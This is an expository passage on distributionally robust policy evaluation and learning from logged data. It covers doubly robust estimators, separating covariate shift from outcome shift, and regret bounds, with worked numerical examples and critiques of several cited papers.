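The bias formula treats the fitted functions as fixed, which would be wrong if the same records were used both to fit and to evaluate them. In the extreme case, a regression could fit every logged record exactly. Every residual $L_i^je^{L_i/\alpha_0} - \hat f_j(X_i,A_i)$ would then be zero, and so would the correction at $\alpha = \alpha_0$, even if the predictions for new people were badly wrong.

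Cross-fitting keeps the two tasks apart. Kallus and colleagues divide the log at random into $K$ parts and do the following for each part:

1. Fit the propensities on all the other parts.
2. Split those other parts into halves, and use the first half to obtain the rough value $\alpha_0$.
3. Use the second half to fit the two outcome regressions at $\alpha_0$.
4. Evaluate the fitted functions on the part left out.

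The estimates $\hat W_0$ and $\hat W_1$ pool the results from all $K$ parts, so every record contributes to the final equations but has no influence on the functions applied to it. Two parts are enough for the theory, and according to the paper, five is a reasonable choice in practice.

With this separation, the theorem requires the product of two terms to shrink faster than $n^{-1/2}$, where one term is the propensity error and the other is the sum of the regression error and the error in $\alpha_0$. If $\alpha_0$ comes from the cross-fitted self-normalised estimator, it is enough for the propensity error to shrink faster than $n^{-1/4}$ and the regression error at least as fast as $n^{-1/4}$. At $n = 10{,}000$, $n^{-1/4}$ is 0.1 and $n^{-1/2}$ is 0.01, so two fairly crude fits can give a precise answer. An analyst who doubts the first $\alpha_0$ can run the procedure again, starting from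 the $\hat\alpha$ it produced.

### Efficiency and performance in simulation

Under these conditions, Kallus and colleagues prove that the estimator is asymptotically normal and semiparametrically efficient, so no regular estimator has a smaller variance in the limit. The result matters even for a randomised trial, where the analyst knows the propensities, because the self-normalised estimator is not efficient.

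The size of the gain follows from the two variance formulas. Let $\bar r(X)$ be the average worst-case weight $r$ among people with covariates $X$. The doubly robust estimator reduces $\sigma^2$ by

$$\alpha^2\,E_P\left[\big(\bar r(X)-1\big)^2\left(\frac{1}{e(\pi(X)\mid X)}-1\right)\right].$$

Since $\bar r(X)$ is also the factor by which the worst case changes the frequency of each kind of person, the gain is large when the worst case is mainly a covariate shift and zero when it is purely an outcome shift. Suppose the younger 40% of people all have a loss of 1 and nobody else does. With 1,000 logged decisions, each made by a fair coin flip, the regression reduces the standard error at $\delta = 0.1$ from 0.022 to 0.016. If everyone instead has a 40% chance of a loss of 1, whatever their age, the covariates don't help predict the loss and the standard error stays at 0.022.

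Kallus and colleagues test the method on simulated data with five actions and two covariates distributed uniformly over a square. Outcomes are normally distributed, with standard deviations from 0.1 for the first action to 0.5 for the fifth. The policy they evaluate chooses more evenly among the actions than the logging policy does, and they use radii of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. They estimate the outcome regressions with gradient-boosted trees, and do the same for the propensities in half of the comparisons. They repeat each setting 30 times with five-fold cross-fitting.

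The paper plots the mean squared errors but does not list them. Once the sample is large enough, the doubly robust estimator has a lower error than the self-normalised one in every setting, and its error falls faster as the sample grows. With about 10,000 records or more, the doubly robust version with estimated propensities is competitive with the methods that use the true ones. When the sample is small, the propensities are unknown and the radius is large, it can be less stable than the simpler self-normalised estimator. The researchers also normalised the propensity weights in their own method because this helped in small samples, although the theorem does not require it.

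The simulation's outcomes are unbounded, while the theorem assumes bounded ones, so the experiment tests the method slightly outside its guarantee. It also evaluates one policy at a time, which localisation depends on, because a rough $\alpha_0$ for one policy may be far from the right value for another, and a search over many policies needs regressions for a range of $\alpha$.

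## Separating covariate shift from outcome shift

A single radius limits the total divergence from the training distribution, and the worst-case joint distribution splits that total between covariates and outcomes in whatever way raises the loss most. But an analyst often knows something about which of the two will shift. For example, if a programme will serve the same people as before in a weaker labour market, the covariates will not change, so a worst case that shifts them describes a population the policy will not serve.

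Suppose half the recipients are younger and half older, and that under some policy 10% of the younger and 70% of the older are out of work. The average loss is 0.4, as for action B in the earlier example, so the joint worst-case loss at $\delta = 0.1$ is again 0.622. In that worst case, older recipients make up 64% of the population, and 22% of the younger and 85% of the older are out of work. The change in the age mix accounts for 0.039 of the divergence and the change in outcomes for 0.061.

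If only the age mix can change, the worst case uses the full radius to raise the share of older people to 72%, and the loss is $0.28\times0.1 + 0.72\times0.7 = 0.532$. If only the outcomes can change, with a radius of 0.1 within each group, worst-case unemployment is 25.7% among younger people and 88.7% among older people, and the loss is 0.572.

The table adds a second policy, under which 40% of each group is out of work.

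| What can change | Policy with losses 0.1 and 0.7 | Policy with losses 0.4 and 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| Age mix and outcomes together | 0.622 | 0.622 |
| Age mix only | 0.532 | 0.400 |
| Outcomes only | 0.572 | 0.622 |

The joint objective gives both policies the same value, because every loss is 0 or 1 and the average losses are equal. The even policy is better under covariate shift, because changes in the age mix don't affect its average loss, but the uneven policy is better under outcome shift, because the probabilities of outcomes that are already close to certain can change less. Choosing the wrong uncertainty set can therefore reverse the choice of policy as well as exaggerate the loss.

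### Covariate shift only

Let $\mu_\pi(x) = E_P[L(\pi)\mid X=x]$ be the average loss of people with covariates $x$. If only the covariates can shift, the worst-case loss is

$$\sup_{KL(Q_X\|P_X)\le\delta}E_{Q_X}[\mu_\pi(X)] = \inf_{\alpha\ge0}\left\{\alpha\log E_P\big[e^{\mu_\pi(X)/\alpha}\big] + \alpha\delta\right\}.$$

The dual for covariate shift alone is the joint dual with each person's loss replaced by the average loss of people with the same covariates. By Jensen's inequality, the worst case under covariate shift alone never exceeds the joint worst case.

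Mandal applies a ball of this kind to treatment effects instead of losses. With two actions, let $\tau(x) = E_P[L(1)-L(0)\mid X=x]$ be the effect of treatment on the loss, so that a negative $\tau$ means a benefit. The robust problem is

$$\min_{\pi\in\Pi}\;\sup_{Q_X}\;E_{Q_X}\big[(2\pi(X)-1)\,\tau(X)\big],$$

where the supremum is over a KL, chi-squared or CVaR set around $P_X$. The factor $2\pi(X)-1$ is 1 for people the policy treats and $-1$ for everyone else. The objective is therefore the loss from the policy's action minus the loss from the opposite action.

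Mandal introduces the value of a policy as its benefit relative to treating nobody, $\pi(X)\tau(X)$ in the notation here, and then replaces this with its benefit relative to taking the opposite action, $(2\pi(X)-1)\tau(X)$. For a fixed population, the replacement doesn't change the ranking of policies, because the second average is twice the first minus $E[\tau(X)]$, which is the same for every policy. In the worst case, the ranking can change, because $E_Q[\tau(X)]$ depends on $Q$ and the worst $Q$ differs between policies.

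Suppose, for example, that the office must train everyone or nobody. Without training, 80% of younger and 20% of older people are out of work; with training, 50% and 40% are. On the training population, training everyone is better than training nobody by 0.05. The table gives worst cases over the age mix at $\delta = 0.1$.

| Quantity protected | Train everyone | Train nobody | Robust choice |
|---|---|---|---|
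| Total loss | 0.472 | 0.632 | Everyone |
| Loss relative to training nobody | 0.060 | 0 | Nobody |
| Loss relative to the opposite action | 0.060 | 0.160 | Everyone |

Mandal notes that the method can also be applied to the benefit relative to treating nobody. The analyst must choose which quantity to protect, which ordinary policy learning never requires.

The comparison with the opposite action also limits how far the robust policy can depart from the ordinary one. Since $(2\pi-1)^2 = 1$ for any policy that doesn't randomise, the mean square of the objective is $S = E_P[\tau(X)^2]$ for all of them. The small-radius approximation is then

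$$\mu + \sqrt{2\delta\,(S-\mu^2)},$$

where $\mu$ is the average of $(2\pi(X)-1)\tau(X)$. For negative $\mu$ this expression increases with $\mu$. Among policies that do better than their opposites, the one with the lowest average therefore also has the lowest approximate worst case, and only the higher-order terms, which matter more at larger radii, can change the choice.

### Mandal's algorithm and its noisy scores

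The algorithm divides the log into three equal parts. It uses one to fit a regression $\hat m(x,a)$ of the loss on covariates and action, and another to fit the propensity of treatment, $\hat e(x)$. Both fits minimise worst-case rather than average prediction error, because the theory requires them to be accurate in every population in the set, including those where a rare kind of person is common. In practice, Mandal fits logistic regressions in small batches. For each batch, the program computes the prediction losses, finds the worst-case weights exactly and takes a weighted gradient step.

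For each record in the remaining part, the algorithm computes a doubly robust score for the treatment effect:

$$\hat\Gamma_i = \hat m(X_i,1) - \hat m(X_i,0) + \frac{A_i-\hat e(X_i)}{\hat e(X_i)\,(1-\hat e(X_i))}\big(L_i-\hat m(X_i,A_i)\big).$$

It then chooses the policy that minimises the worst reweighted average of $(2\pi(X_i)-1)\hat\Gamma_i$. Exact optimisation over decision trees is computationally hard at depth two or more, so Mandal alternates between two steps. The first fits a classification tree to the signs of the scores, giving more weight to records with large scores or large worst-case weights. The second recomputes the worst-case weights against the average of all the trees so far. At the end, the program keeps the tree with the best worst-case value.

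The scores are right on average for each $x$, but each score includes the noise in one person's outcome. Because the algorithm weights every record separately, the worst case can put more weight on records whose outcomes were worse by chance, which is a form of outcome shift.

A programme with no covariates can have no covariate shift. If training lowers unemployment from 0.5 to 0.3 and a fair coin decides who is trained, the covariate-only worst case for training everyone is $-0.2$ at every radius. But even with the exact regression and propensities, the scores are 1.2, 0.8, $-0.8$ and $-1.2$, with probabilities 0.15, 0.25, 0.35 and 0.25, and their KL worst case at $\delta = 0.1$ is about $+0.23$. More data doesn't close this gap. The paper has a lemma to the contrary, but the last steps of its proof equate a worst case over whole records with a worst case over covariates alone.

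The algorithm therefore solves a joint problem over covariates and outcomes, which is more pessimistic than Mandal's covariate-only objective. The noise level also depends on the old propensities, so the worst case partly reflects how the old decision-maker chose actions, as in the formula of Faury and colleagues.

Mandal's version for known groups does not have this problem. It averages the scores within each group first and then reweights the group averages:

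$$\min_{\pi\in\Pi}\;\max_{p}\;\sum_{g=1}^k p_g\left\{\frac1{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}(2\pi(X_i)-1)\,\hat\Gamma_i\right\},$$

where $n_g$ is the number of records in group $g$ and the proportions $p$ stay within the radius of those in the log. The noise averages out as the groups grow, and the worst case can change only the mix of groups. The cost is that the analyst must name the groups beforehand, and the objective gives no protection against a changed mix within a group.

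Mo and colleagues handle covariate shift with a chi-squared ball and a plug-in estimator, which replaces the true treatment effect at each $x$ with an estimate. The fitted effect contains no noise from the individual record, so the reweighting depends only on the covariates. However, errors in the fit carry over directly, without the correction that a doubly robust score provides. Guo, Liu and colleagues also assume pure covariate shift in *Distributionally Robust Policy Evaluation under General Covariate Shift in Contextual Bandits* (2024). They use robust regression to estimate how outcomes depend on covariates and actions, and they aim to evaluate a given policy rather than learn one.

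Wang and colleagues question whether worst-case protection against covariate shift is needed at all, since an analyst who has covariates from the new setting can simply correct for the shift. A hospital with a list of next month's patients can do this, but a state can't if it will publish a rule now and extend it later to counties it has not yet chosen. An uncertainty ball over the covariates, or over the mix of groups, is still useful in that case.

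### Separate radii

If both shifts are possible but the analyst has different expectations about each, the natural approach is to set separate radii, $\delta_X$ for the covariates and $\delta_L$ for the outcomes at each $x$. *Factored DRO* (Mu, Chandak and colleagues, 2022) does this.

The two limits lead to two duals, one inside the other. For fixed covariates, the worst outcomes have the loss

$$v_\pi(x) = \inf_{\beta\ge0}\left\{\beta\log E_P\big[e^{L(\pi)/\beta}\mid X=x\big] + \beta\,\delta_L\right\}.$$

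The worst covariate distribution then gives more weight to people for whom this value is high:

$$\inf_{\alpha\ge0}\left\{\alpha\log E_P\big[e^{v_\pi(X)/\alpha}\big] + \alpha\,\delta_X\right\}.$$

This order works because the limit on outcomes applies separately at each $x$, so the worst outcomes for older people are the same whether they make up 50% or 72% of the population. Setting $\delta_L = 0$ gives the covariate-only problem, and setting $\delta_X = 0$ leaves the average of $v_\pi(X)$, which is the outcome-only problem.

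By the chain rule, every distribution that satisfies both limits is within the joint radius $\delta_X+\delta_L$. In the two-group example, separate limits with equal radii give nearly the same worst-case loss as the joint limit. The loss is 0.621 when both radii are 0.05, compared with 0.622 for a joint radius of 0.1. It is 0.711 when both are 0.1, compared with 0.713 for a joint radius of 0.2. Separate radii help mainly when the analyst has reason to make one much smaller than the other.

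Estimating $v_\pi(x)$ directly requires several records with the same covariates and the action $\pi(x)$. Ten covariates with four values each have more than a million combinations, and a continuous covariate has infinitely many values. The requirement is reasonable, though, if the only covariate is whether a patient is fully conscious, as in the policies that Shen and colleagues learn from the stroke trial. They solve the KL version with separate balls by gradient descent on the policy's parameters and the dual variable together.

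With continuous covariates, each $x$ usually appears in the log only once. The inner dual is then

$$\inf_{\beta\ge0}\left\{\beta\log e^{L_i/\beta} + \beta\,\delta_L\right\} = L_i,$$

because reweighting a single outcome changes nothing. A direct calculation would still return a number, but without any protection against outcome shift. As Wang and colleagues point out, the method of Mu and colleagues covers only finite sets of covariate values and policies.

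### Outcome shift only

Wang and colleagues take the case $\delta_X = 0$ and allow general covariates. Their objective is

$$E_{P_X}\left[\sup_{KL(Q_{L\mid X}\|P_{L\mid X})\le\delta}E_{Q_{L\mid X}}\big[L(\pi)\mid X\big]\right].$$

To avoid computing an average at each $x$, they use the dual with two unknowns. With the extra unknown $c$ from the second section, define

$$\ell(L;\alpha,c) = c + \alpha\delta + \alpha\big(e^{(L-c)/\alpha}-1\big).$$

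At each $x$, the worst-case loss is the minimum of $E_P[\ell(L(\pi);\alpha,c)\mid X=x]$ over $\alpha$ and $c$. (Wang and colleagues write the formula for rewards and use $c-\alpha$ as the second unknown.) In the two-group example, the minimisers are $\alpha\approx0.881$ and $c\approx0.169$ for the younger group, and $\alpha\approx0.822$ and $c\approx0.805$ for the older one. Adding $\alpha\delta$ to $c$ gives 0.257 and 0.887, the values found earlier.

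The best $\alpha$ and $c$ thus become functions of $x$. The two-unknown form is useful because it contains no logarithm outside the average. The mean of the separate minima is therefore the minimum of a single mean over functions:

$$\inf_{\alpha(\cdot),\,c(\cdot)}E_P\big[\ell\big(L(\pi);\alpha(X),c(X)\big)\big].$$

This has the form of a regression problem. The analyst can fit smooth functions that use data from people with similar $x$, so there is no need for many records at the same $x$.

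Wang and colleagues build the functions from cubic splines, which are cubic polynomials joined smoothly end to end, and choose the coefficients that minimise the average of $\ell$ over the records whose action agrees with the policy. In the theory, the set of functions can grow richer as the log grows. This step needs no propensity weights because, at a given $x$, a weight would multiply the whole objective by the same positive number without changing the minimising $\alpha$ and $c$. The program uses the Nelder–Mead method, a derivative-free search, and keeps $\alpha(x)$ at or above 0.001.

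The smoothness assumption becomes demanding when there are many covariates. If the true functions have $p$ derivatives and there are $d$ covariates, the error is of order $(\log n/n)^{p/(2p+d)}$. The theory requires this error to shrink faster than $n^{-1/4}$, which is possible only if $p > d/2$. With twenty covariates, for example, the functions must have more than ten derivatives.

The limit applies separately at each $x$, which affects both the answer and the computation. Suppose that the younger never lose and that the older lose with probability 0.4. A limit of 0.1 in each group raises the overall loss from 0.2 to 0.311. If the limit applies to the average divergence across groups instead, the worst case puts a divergence of 0.2 on the older group and none on the younger, and the loss rises to 0.356. The joint worst case is 0.395. Wang and colleagues' set is therefore smaller than the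 set of all distributions in the joint ball that leave the covariates unchanged. In the original example the distinction hardly matters, and both versions give 0.572.

### Removing the bias from the fitted functions

The doubly robust correction from the previous section applies to $\ell$ as well. With fitted functions $\hat\alpha$ and $\hat c$, let $\hat\ell_i = \ell(L_i;\hat\alpha(X_i),\hat c(X_i))$, and let $\hat g(x)$ be a regression of this quantity on the covariates among agreeing records. The estimate is

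$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\left\{\hat g(X_i) + w_i\big(\hat\ell_i-\hat g(X_i)\big)\right\},$$

where $w_i$ is the propensity weight. For cross-fitting, Wang and colleagues use at least three parts of the log in rotation: one to fit the propensities and the functions $\hat\alpha$ and $\hat c$, another to fit $\hat g$, and a third to evaluate the formula.

As with the joint ball, errors in the propensities and in $\hat g$ enter as a product, and errors in $\hat\alpha$ and $\hat c$ have only a second-order effect. For the younger group in the example, using $\alpha = 1$ and $c = 0.25$ instead of 0.881 and 0.169 raises the worst-case loss by 0.006. Halving both errors reduces the increase to 0.0016.

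By weak duality, any positive $\alpha(x)$ and any $c(x)$ give an upper bound on the worst-case loss. Apart from sampling error, poorly fitted functions can therefore only overstate a policy's worst-case loss. They can still distort a comparison between policies if the fit is worse for one action than for another.

The theorem on the estimate's normal distribution also requires that, for each action and nearly every $x$, the largest possible loss has a conditional probability below $e^{-\delta}$, so that the best $\alpha(x)$ is positive. At $\delta = 0.1$, a binary outcome satisfies this only if nearly every kind of person has more than a 9.5% chance of the good outcome under each action.

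### One fit per action instead of one per policy

With a joint ball, every policy has its own $\alpha$, which makes localisation awkward in a search over many policies. Outcome shift with a separate limit at each $x$ removes the difficulty. At a given $x$, the policy matters only through the action $a=\pi(x)$, so the best dual variables depend only on that action:

$$\alpha_\pi(x) = \alpha_{\pi(x)}(x), \qquad c_\pi(x) = c_{\pi(x)}(x).$$

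With three actions, the analyst fits three pairs of functions in each rotation, no matter how many policies the class contains. A limit on the average divergence would not allow this shortcut, because a single $\alpha$ would depend on everyone's losses under the policy.

Once the fits are done, each record has a score for each action:

$$\hat s_i(a) = \hat g_a(X_i) + \frac{1\{A_i=a\}}{\hat e(a\mid X_i)}\Big(\ell\big(L_i;\hat\alpha_a(X_i),\hat c_a(X_i)\big)-\hat g_a(X_i)\Big).$$

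The learned policy minimises the sum of $\hat s_i(\pi(X_i))$. This is the same computation as in ordinary policy learning, with different scores, so existing decision-tree software can do it. Wang and colleagues use the policytree package. They leave continuous actions, such as drug doses, as an open problem.

If the class contains every policy, the robust choice at each $x$ is the action with the lowest worst-case loss there. For binary outcomes, this is also the action with the lowest ordinary loss, except where two actions both have a worst-case loss of 1. The robust choice can differ from the ordinary one when the class is restricted, as in the comparison of the even and uneven policies.

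### Adding a measured covariate shift

The outcome-only method extends to a new population whose covariates the analyst has observed. Let $r(x) = dQ_X/dP_X(x)$ be the ratio of the new covariate distribution to the logged one. One way to estimate $r$ is to train a classifier to tell the $m$ new covariate records from the $n$ logged ones, and multiply its odds that a record is new by $n/m$. The worst-case loss in the new population is the average over $P_X$ of $r(X)$ times the worst-case loss at $X$.

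The functions $\alpha(x)$ and $c(x)$ stay the same, because they depend only on outcomes at each $x$. If 60% of the new population is older, the covariate correction alone raises the loss in the first example from 0.4 to 0.46. Guarding against outcome shift as well raises it to $0.4\times0.257 + 0.6\times0.887 = 0.635$.

The estimator averages $\hat g$ over the new covariates and multiplies the propensity weights in the correction term by the estimated ratio:

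$$\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m\hat g(\tilde X_j) + \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\hat r(X_i)\,w_i\,\big(\hat\ell_i-\hat g(X_i)\big),$$

where $\tilde X_j$ are the new covariates. It requires a bounded ratio, so it can't cover kinds of people whom the log lacks. The paper's variance formula multiplies the variance from the new covariates by $m/n$, which would mean that collecting more of them makes the estimate less precise. The factor should be $n/m$.

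### Evidence from a simulation and a job-counselling trial

Wang and colleagues compare their method with the self-normalised learner of Blanchet and colleagues, which guards against joint shift. Both methods use the same radius and estimate the propensities with random forests. Wang and colleagues assume no covariate shift and score the policies by their worst-case loss under outcome shift alone. Only their method optimises that quantity, so with enough data and the same policy class it should score better by construction.

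The simulation has three actions and five covariates in the unit ball. Each action's average reward is linear in the covariates, with coefficient vectors 120 degrees apart, and the noise is normal with standard deviations of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. The old policy chose the action with the highest average reward half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time. The researchers trained on logs of 7,500 to 19,500 records, with 50 random seeds.

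The table gives worst-case losses at 19,500 records, where loss is minus reward. The last column gives the exact value for a policy that ignores shift and always picks the action with the lowest average loss, assuming the covariates are uniform over the ball. This column is not from the paper.

| Radius δ | Outcome-only method | Joint-shift benchmark | Lowest average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −0.231 | −0.066 | −0.248 |
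| 0.1 | −0.168 | −0.062 | −0.182 |
| 0.2 | −0.083 | −0.022 | −0.090 |

The outcome-only method performs much better than the benchmark, and its performance was already nearly as good with 7,500 records. It performs slightly worse than the non-robust policy, which has the advantage of using the true averages. Wang and colleagues do not include a learned policy that ignores shift, so the experiment cannot show how much of the performance comes from robustness.

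They attribute the benchmark's results to the conservatism of the joint ball, but this can't be the main reason at the two smaller radii. The policy with the lowest average loss has a joint worst-case loss of about $-0.22$ at $\delta = 0.05$ and $-0.14$ at $\delta = 0.1$. Minimising the joint objective over a class that contains this policy would give a joint worst-case loss at least as low, and an even lower outcome-only loss because the outcome-only uncertainty set is smaller. The benchmark's losses of $-0.066$ and $-0.062$ are much higher, which suggests a problem with its optimiser, its estimated propensities or its policy class.

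A second test draws 100 data sets whose reward distributions are shifted in random directions to a KL divergence of 0.1 from the original, and records each policy's highest average loss. With 19,500 records and 20 seeds, the highest loss was $-0.217$ for the outcome-only method and $-0.202$ for the benchmark. This gain of 0.015 is much smaller than the 0.106 gain in the exact worst case at the same radius, because random shifts seldom resemble the worst one. At 7,500 records, the confidence intervals overlap.

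The real data come from a large randomised experiment in France that compared intensive counselling for unemployed people by a public agency with a similar programme run by private agencies. The loss is 1 for people who had not found work within six months. Wang and colleagues report, in a plot without printed numbers, that their method had better worst-case values than the benchmark over 50 seeds.

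Because this outcome is binary, the joint objective ranks policies by their ordinary average loss until the worst case reaches 1. The benchmark is then, in effect, a non-robust learner, and the French comparison comes closer than the simulation to testing what outcome robustness adds. But the researchers computed the worst cases from data generated by the same experiment and did not observe the policies in a later year or a different labour market.

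## How much data worst-case learning needs

The limit theorem for the self-normalised estimator applies to a policy fixed in advance. A learned policy is different because the analyst picks it for its low estimated worst-case loss, and part of that low estimate may be luck. Robust regret measures the cost of picking the wrong policy. Let $\hat\pi$ be the policy in $\Pi$ with the lowest estimate $\hat R_\delta$, and $\pi^*$ the policy with the lowest true worst-case loss. The robust regret of $\hat\pi$ is

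$$R_\delta(\hat\pi) - R_\delta(\pi^*).$$

Blanchet and colleagues mention a more demanding definition, which compares the learned policy with the best policy for each population separately and takes the largest shortfall. No amount of data brings this shortfall to zero. Suppose action A always loses 0.5, while action B loses 1 with probability 0.4 and nothing otherwise. Within a radius of 0.1, B's expected loss can be anything from 0.192 to 0.622, so B can be worse than A by up to 0.122 or better by up to 0.308. Even an analyst who knows $P$ exactly risks a shortfall of 0.122 by always choosing B, or 0.087 by choosing B with probability 0.72. Which action is better also depends on the definition, since A has the lower worst-case loss and B the smaller worst-case shortfall.

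### Twice the largest estimation error

The proofs start by splitting the regret into three differences:

$$\big[R_\delta(\hat\pi)-\hat R_\delta(\hat\pi)\big] + \big[\hat R_\delta(\hat\pi)-\hat R_\delta(\pi^*)\big] + \big[\hat R_\delta(\pi^*)-R_\delta(\pi^*)\big].$$

The middle one is at most zero, because $\hat\pi$ has the lowest estimate in the class. The other two are estimation errors, so

$$R_\delta(\hat\pi) - R_\delta(\pi^*) \le 2\sup_{\pi\in\Pi}\big|\hat R_\delta(\pi)-R_\delta(\pi)\big|.$$

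The supremum is necessary because nobody knows beforehand which policy will have the lowest estimated loss. Suppose one policy has a worst-case loss of 0.622, 1,000 others each have a worst-case loss of 0.650, and the estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.022. The lowest of the 1,000 estimates is typically about 0.58, so the analyst will usually pick one of the worse policies.

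The argument also assumes that the algorithm finds the exact minimum of $\hat R_\delta$. The algorithm of Blanchet and colleagues alternates between improving the policy at a fixed $\alpha$ and updating $\alpha$, and it can stop at a local optimum. If it returns a policy whose $\hat R_\delta$ is 0.03 above the minimum, the regret bound rises by 0.03.

### From worst-case losses to ordinary averages

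In ordinary policy learning, each estimate is an average over records, and standard theory bounds the largest error among many averages. The worst-case loss instead involves the logarithm of an average of exponentials and a minimum over $\alpha$. The exponentials become extreme when $\alpha$ is small. At $\alpha = 0.05$, for example, a loss of 1 has about 485 million times the weight of a loss of 0.

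Blanchet and colleagues avoid the exponentials by comparing quantiles. If the quantiles of two loss distributions never differ by more than $T$, then $e^{L/\alpha}$ differs by a factor of at most $e^{T/\alpha}$ at each quantile, and so does its average. Taking logs and multiplying by $\alpha$ leaves a difference of at most $T$, and the term $\alpha\delta$ cancels because it is the same for both distributions. Since this holds at every $\alpha$, the two worst-case losses also differ by at most $T$.

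The errors in the quantiles still need a bound. If the loss has a density of at least $b$ everywhere on $[0,M]$, its cumulative distribution function has a slope of at least $b$, so an error of $h$ in the function's value moves a quantile by at most $h/b$. The function's value at $\ell$ is the probability $P(L(\pi)\le\ell)$, an ordinary average that propensity weighting can estimate. It is therefore enough to bound the largest error in these estimates over all policies and all values of $\ell$.

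This step fails for binary losses. If the probability of a loss of 1 changes from 0.50 to 0.51, the quantile at 0.495 jumps from 0 to 1. For losses with finitely many values, Blanchet and colleagues instead use the total variation distance $TV$, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of outcomes. If every possible loss has probability at least $b$ and $TV$ is below $b/2$, the worst-case losses differ by at most $(2M/b)\,TV$.

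### The size of a policy class

The largest of $N$ independent normal errors grows roughly like $\sqrt{2\log N}$, so a class with more policies needs more data. But the number of policies can overstate how much data is needed. A threshold rule with a continuous cut-off has infinitely many versions, and those with nearby cut-offs have almost the same errors.

The Hamming entropy integral takes this overlap into account. The Hamming distance between two policies is the share of records on which they choose different actions. Let $N(\epsilon)$ be the smallest number of policies such that every policy in the class is within distance $\epsilon$ of one of them, for the least favourable set of $n$ covariate values. The integral is

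$$J(\Pi) = \int_0^1\sqrt{\log N(s^2)}\;ds.$$

$J$ adds up the effective number of policies over all levels of resolution. For a finite class, $J$ is at most $\sqrt{\log|\Pi|}$, which is 2.63 for 1,000 policies. Another example is the class of rules that treat everyone whose years of schooling meet a cut-off. Cut-offs spaced $2\epsilon$ apart in population share are enough to cover this class at resolution $\epsilon$, so $N(\epsilon)$ is about $1/(2\epsilon)$ and $J$ is about 1 in a large logged dataset.

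With two actions, $J$ is at most $2.5\sqrt{VC}$, where $VC$ is the VC dimension, the largest number of people to whom the class can assign every possible pattern of treatment. Linear threshold rules on five covariates with an intercept have a VC dimension of 6, so $J \le 6.12$. If the class contains every policy and no two people share the same covariates, the class can fit every record separately. $J$ then grows in proportion to $\sqrt n$, so the regret bounds do not shrink as $n$ grows.

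### Matching rates

Blanchet and colleagues keep the assumptions of their limit theorem, including known propensities. Let $\eta$ be the lower limit on overlap, and $b$ the lower limit on the conditional density of the loss over $[0,M]$ for every action and every $x$. With probability at least $1-\varepsilon$, the regret is then at most

$$\frac{4}{b\,\eta\sqrt n}\left(24(\sqrt2+1)\,J(\Pi) + \sqrt{2\log(2/\varepsilon)} + C\right),$$

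where $C$ is a universal constant with no stated value. A similar bound holds for losses with finitely many values, each with probability at least $b$.

The radius does not appear in the bound because it cancelled in the comparison of quantiles. But a larger radius makes the worst case depend more on rare, high losses. In the earlier example of an outcome with probability 0.01, the standard error at $\delta = 0.5$ was more than six times its value at $\delta = 0$. The bound can still hold at every radius because the condition on $b$ limits how rare high losses can be. With an outcome of probability 0.01, $b$ can be at most 0.01, which makes the bound very large at every radius, including small radii where rare outcomes matter little. The condition also excludes normally distributed losses, which Blanchet and colleagues use in their simulations.

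Their lower bound covers two actions and radii up to 0.226. For any learning method and any $n \ge J^2$, some distribution makes the expected regret at least

$$\frac{M\,J(\Pi)}{100\sqrt n}.$$

A simple case shows why the rate cannot be faster. Suppose two actions lead to a loss of 1 with probabilities just above and just below 0.5, and each action appears equally often in a log of $n$ records. The estimated difference between them has a standard error of about $1/\sqrt n$. If the true difference is also $1/\sqrt n$, the analyst picks the wrong action about 16% of the time. At $\delta = 0.1$, the worst-case loss rises by about 0.93 per unit of probability near 0.5, so the expected regret is about $0.15/\sqrt n$. With $k$ groups, each with its own near-tie and $n/k$ records, the expected regret is about $0.15\sqrt{k/n}$.

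Blanchet and colleagues state the lower bound for all distributions with unconfoundedness, overlap and bounded losses, which is a larger set than their upper bound covers. The near-tie example meets the conditions of the upper bound for discrete losses, with $b$ close to 0.5, so $1/\sqrt n$ is the best possible rate under those conditions too.

### Five billion records

A rate of $1/\sqrt n$ means that four times as much data halves the bound, but it does not tell an analyst how much data is enough. Take linear rules on five covariates, overlap of 0.2, a density bound of 1 and 95% confidence. Leaving out the unknown constant $C$, the upper bound is

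$$\frac{4}{0.2\sqrt n}\,(57.9\times6.12 + 2.7) \approx \frac{7150}{\sqrt n}.$$

The guarantee reaches a regret of 0.1 only with about five billion records, assuming the loss density is at least 1. This is optimistic if losses range from 0 to 1, because such a density must be uniform, which gives every policy the same loss. Lowering the density bound to 0.5 raises the requirement to about 20 billion records.

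The lower bound is no more useful than the upper bound for choosing a sample size. For these rules it is at most $0.061/\sqrt n$, so the upper bound is more than 100,000 times as large.

A rough calculation for 1,000 policies suggests that the upper bound is very loose. Suppose each policy has the loss distribution of action B and agrees with a coin-flip log half the time, and the errors are approximately normal. With a standard correction for 1,000 comparisons, about 3,300 records are enough to keep twice the largest error below 0.1 with 95% confidence. The theorem requires about 1.8 billion for the same problem. Most of the difference comes from inequalities in the proof that hold for every policy class and every distribution.

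### What later work relaxes

Later papers drop the assumption of known propensities and study other kinds of shift. In the table, $d$ is the number of parameters that describe a policy, and "product" is the propensity error multiplied by the outcome-regression error.

| Work | What may shift | Propensities | Upper bound on regret, up to constants | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blanchet and colleagues | Covariates and outcomes jointly | Known | $J/\sqrt n$ | $J/\sqrt n$, two actions |
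| Kallus and colleagues | Covariates and outcomes jointly | Estimated | $J/\sqrt n$ + product | – |
| Wang and colleagues | Outcomes given covariates | Estimated | $J/\sqrt n$ | $\sqrt{D_N/n}$ |
| Mandal | Covariates; KL, chi-squared or CVaR | Estimated | $\sqrt{d\log n/n}$ + product | – |

Kallus and colleagues use a random forest to find logged records similar to a given person, and the losses in those records give the regression at any $\alpha$ the search might try. As with a single policy, propensity and regression errors that shrink faster than $n^{-1/4}$ do not affect the overall rate.

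Their bound depends on the radius $\delta$, unlike that of Blanchet and colleagues. It contains the factor $1/\delta$, their upper limit on $\alpha$. They also assume a positive lower limit on $\alpha$ across all policies. The bound grows without limit as $\delta$ approaches zero, but the problem then becomes ordinary policy learning, so the growth must come from the proof. In their simulations, the doubly robust learner improved the worst-case value by about 1% at $\delta = 0.1$ and by less at larger radii. Its running time grows with $n^2$, compared with $n$ for the self-normalised learner, and they recommend trying both.

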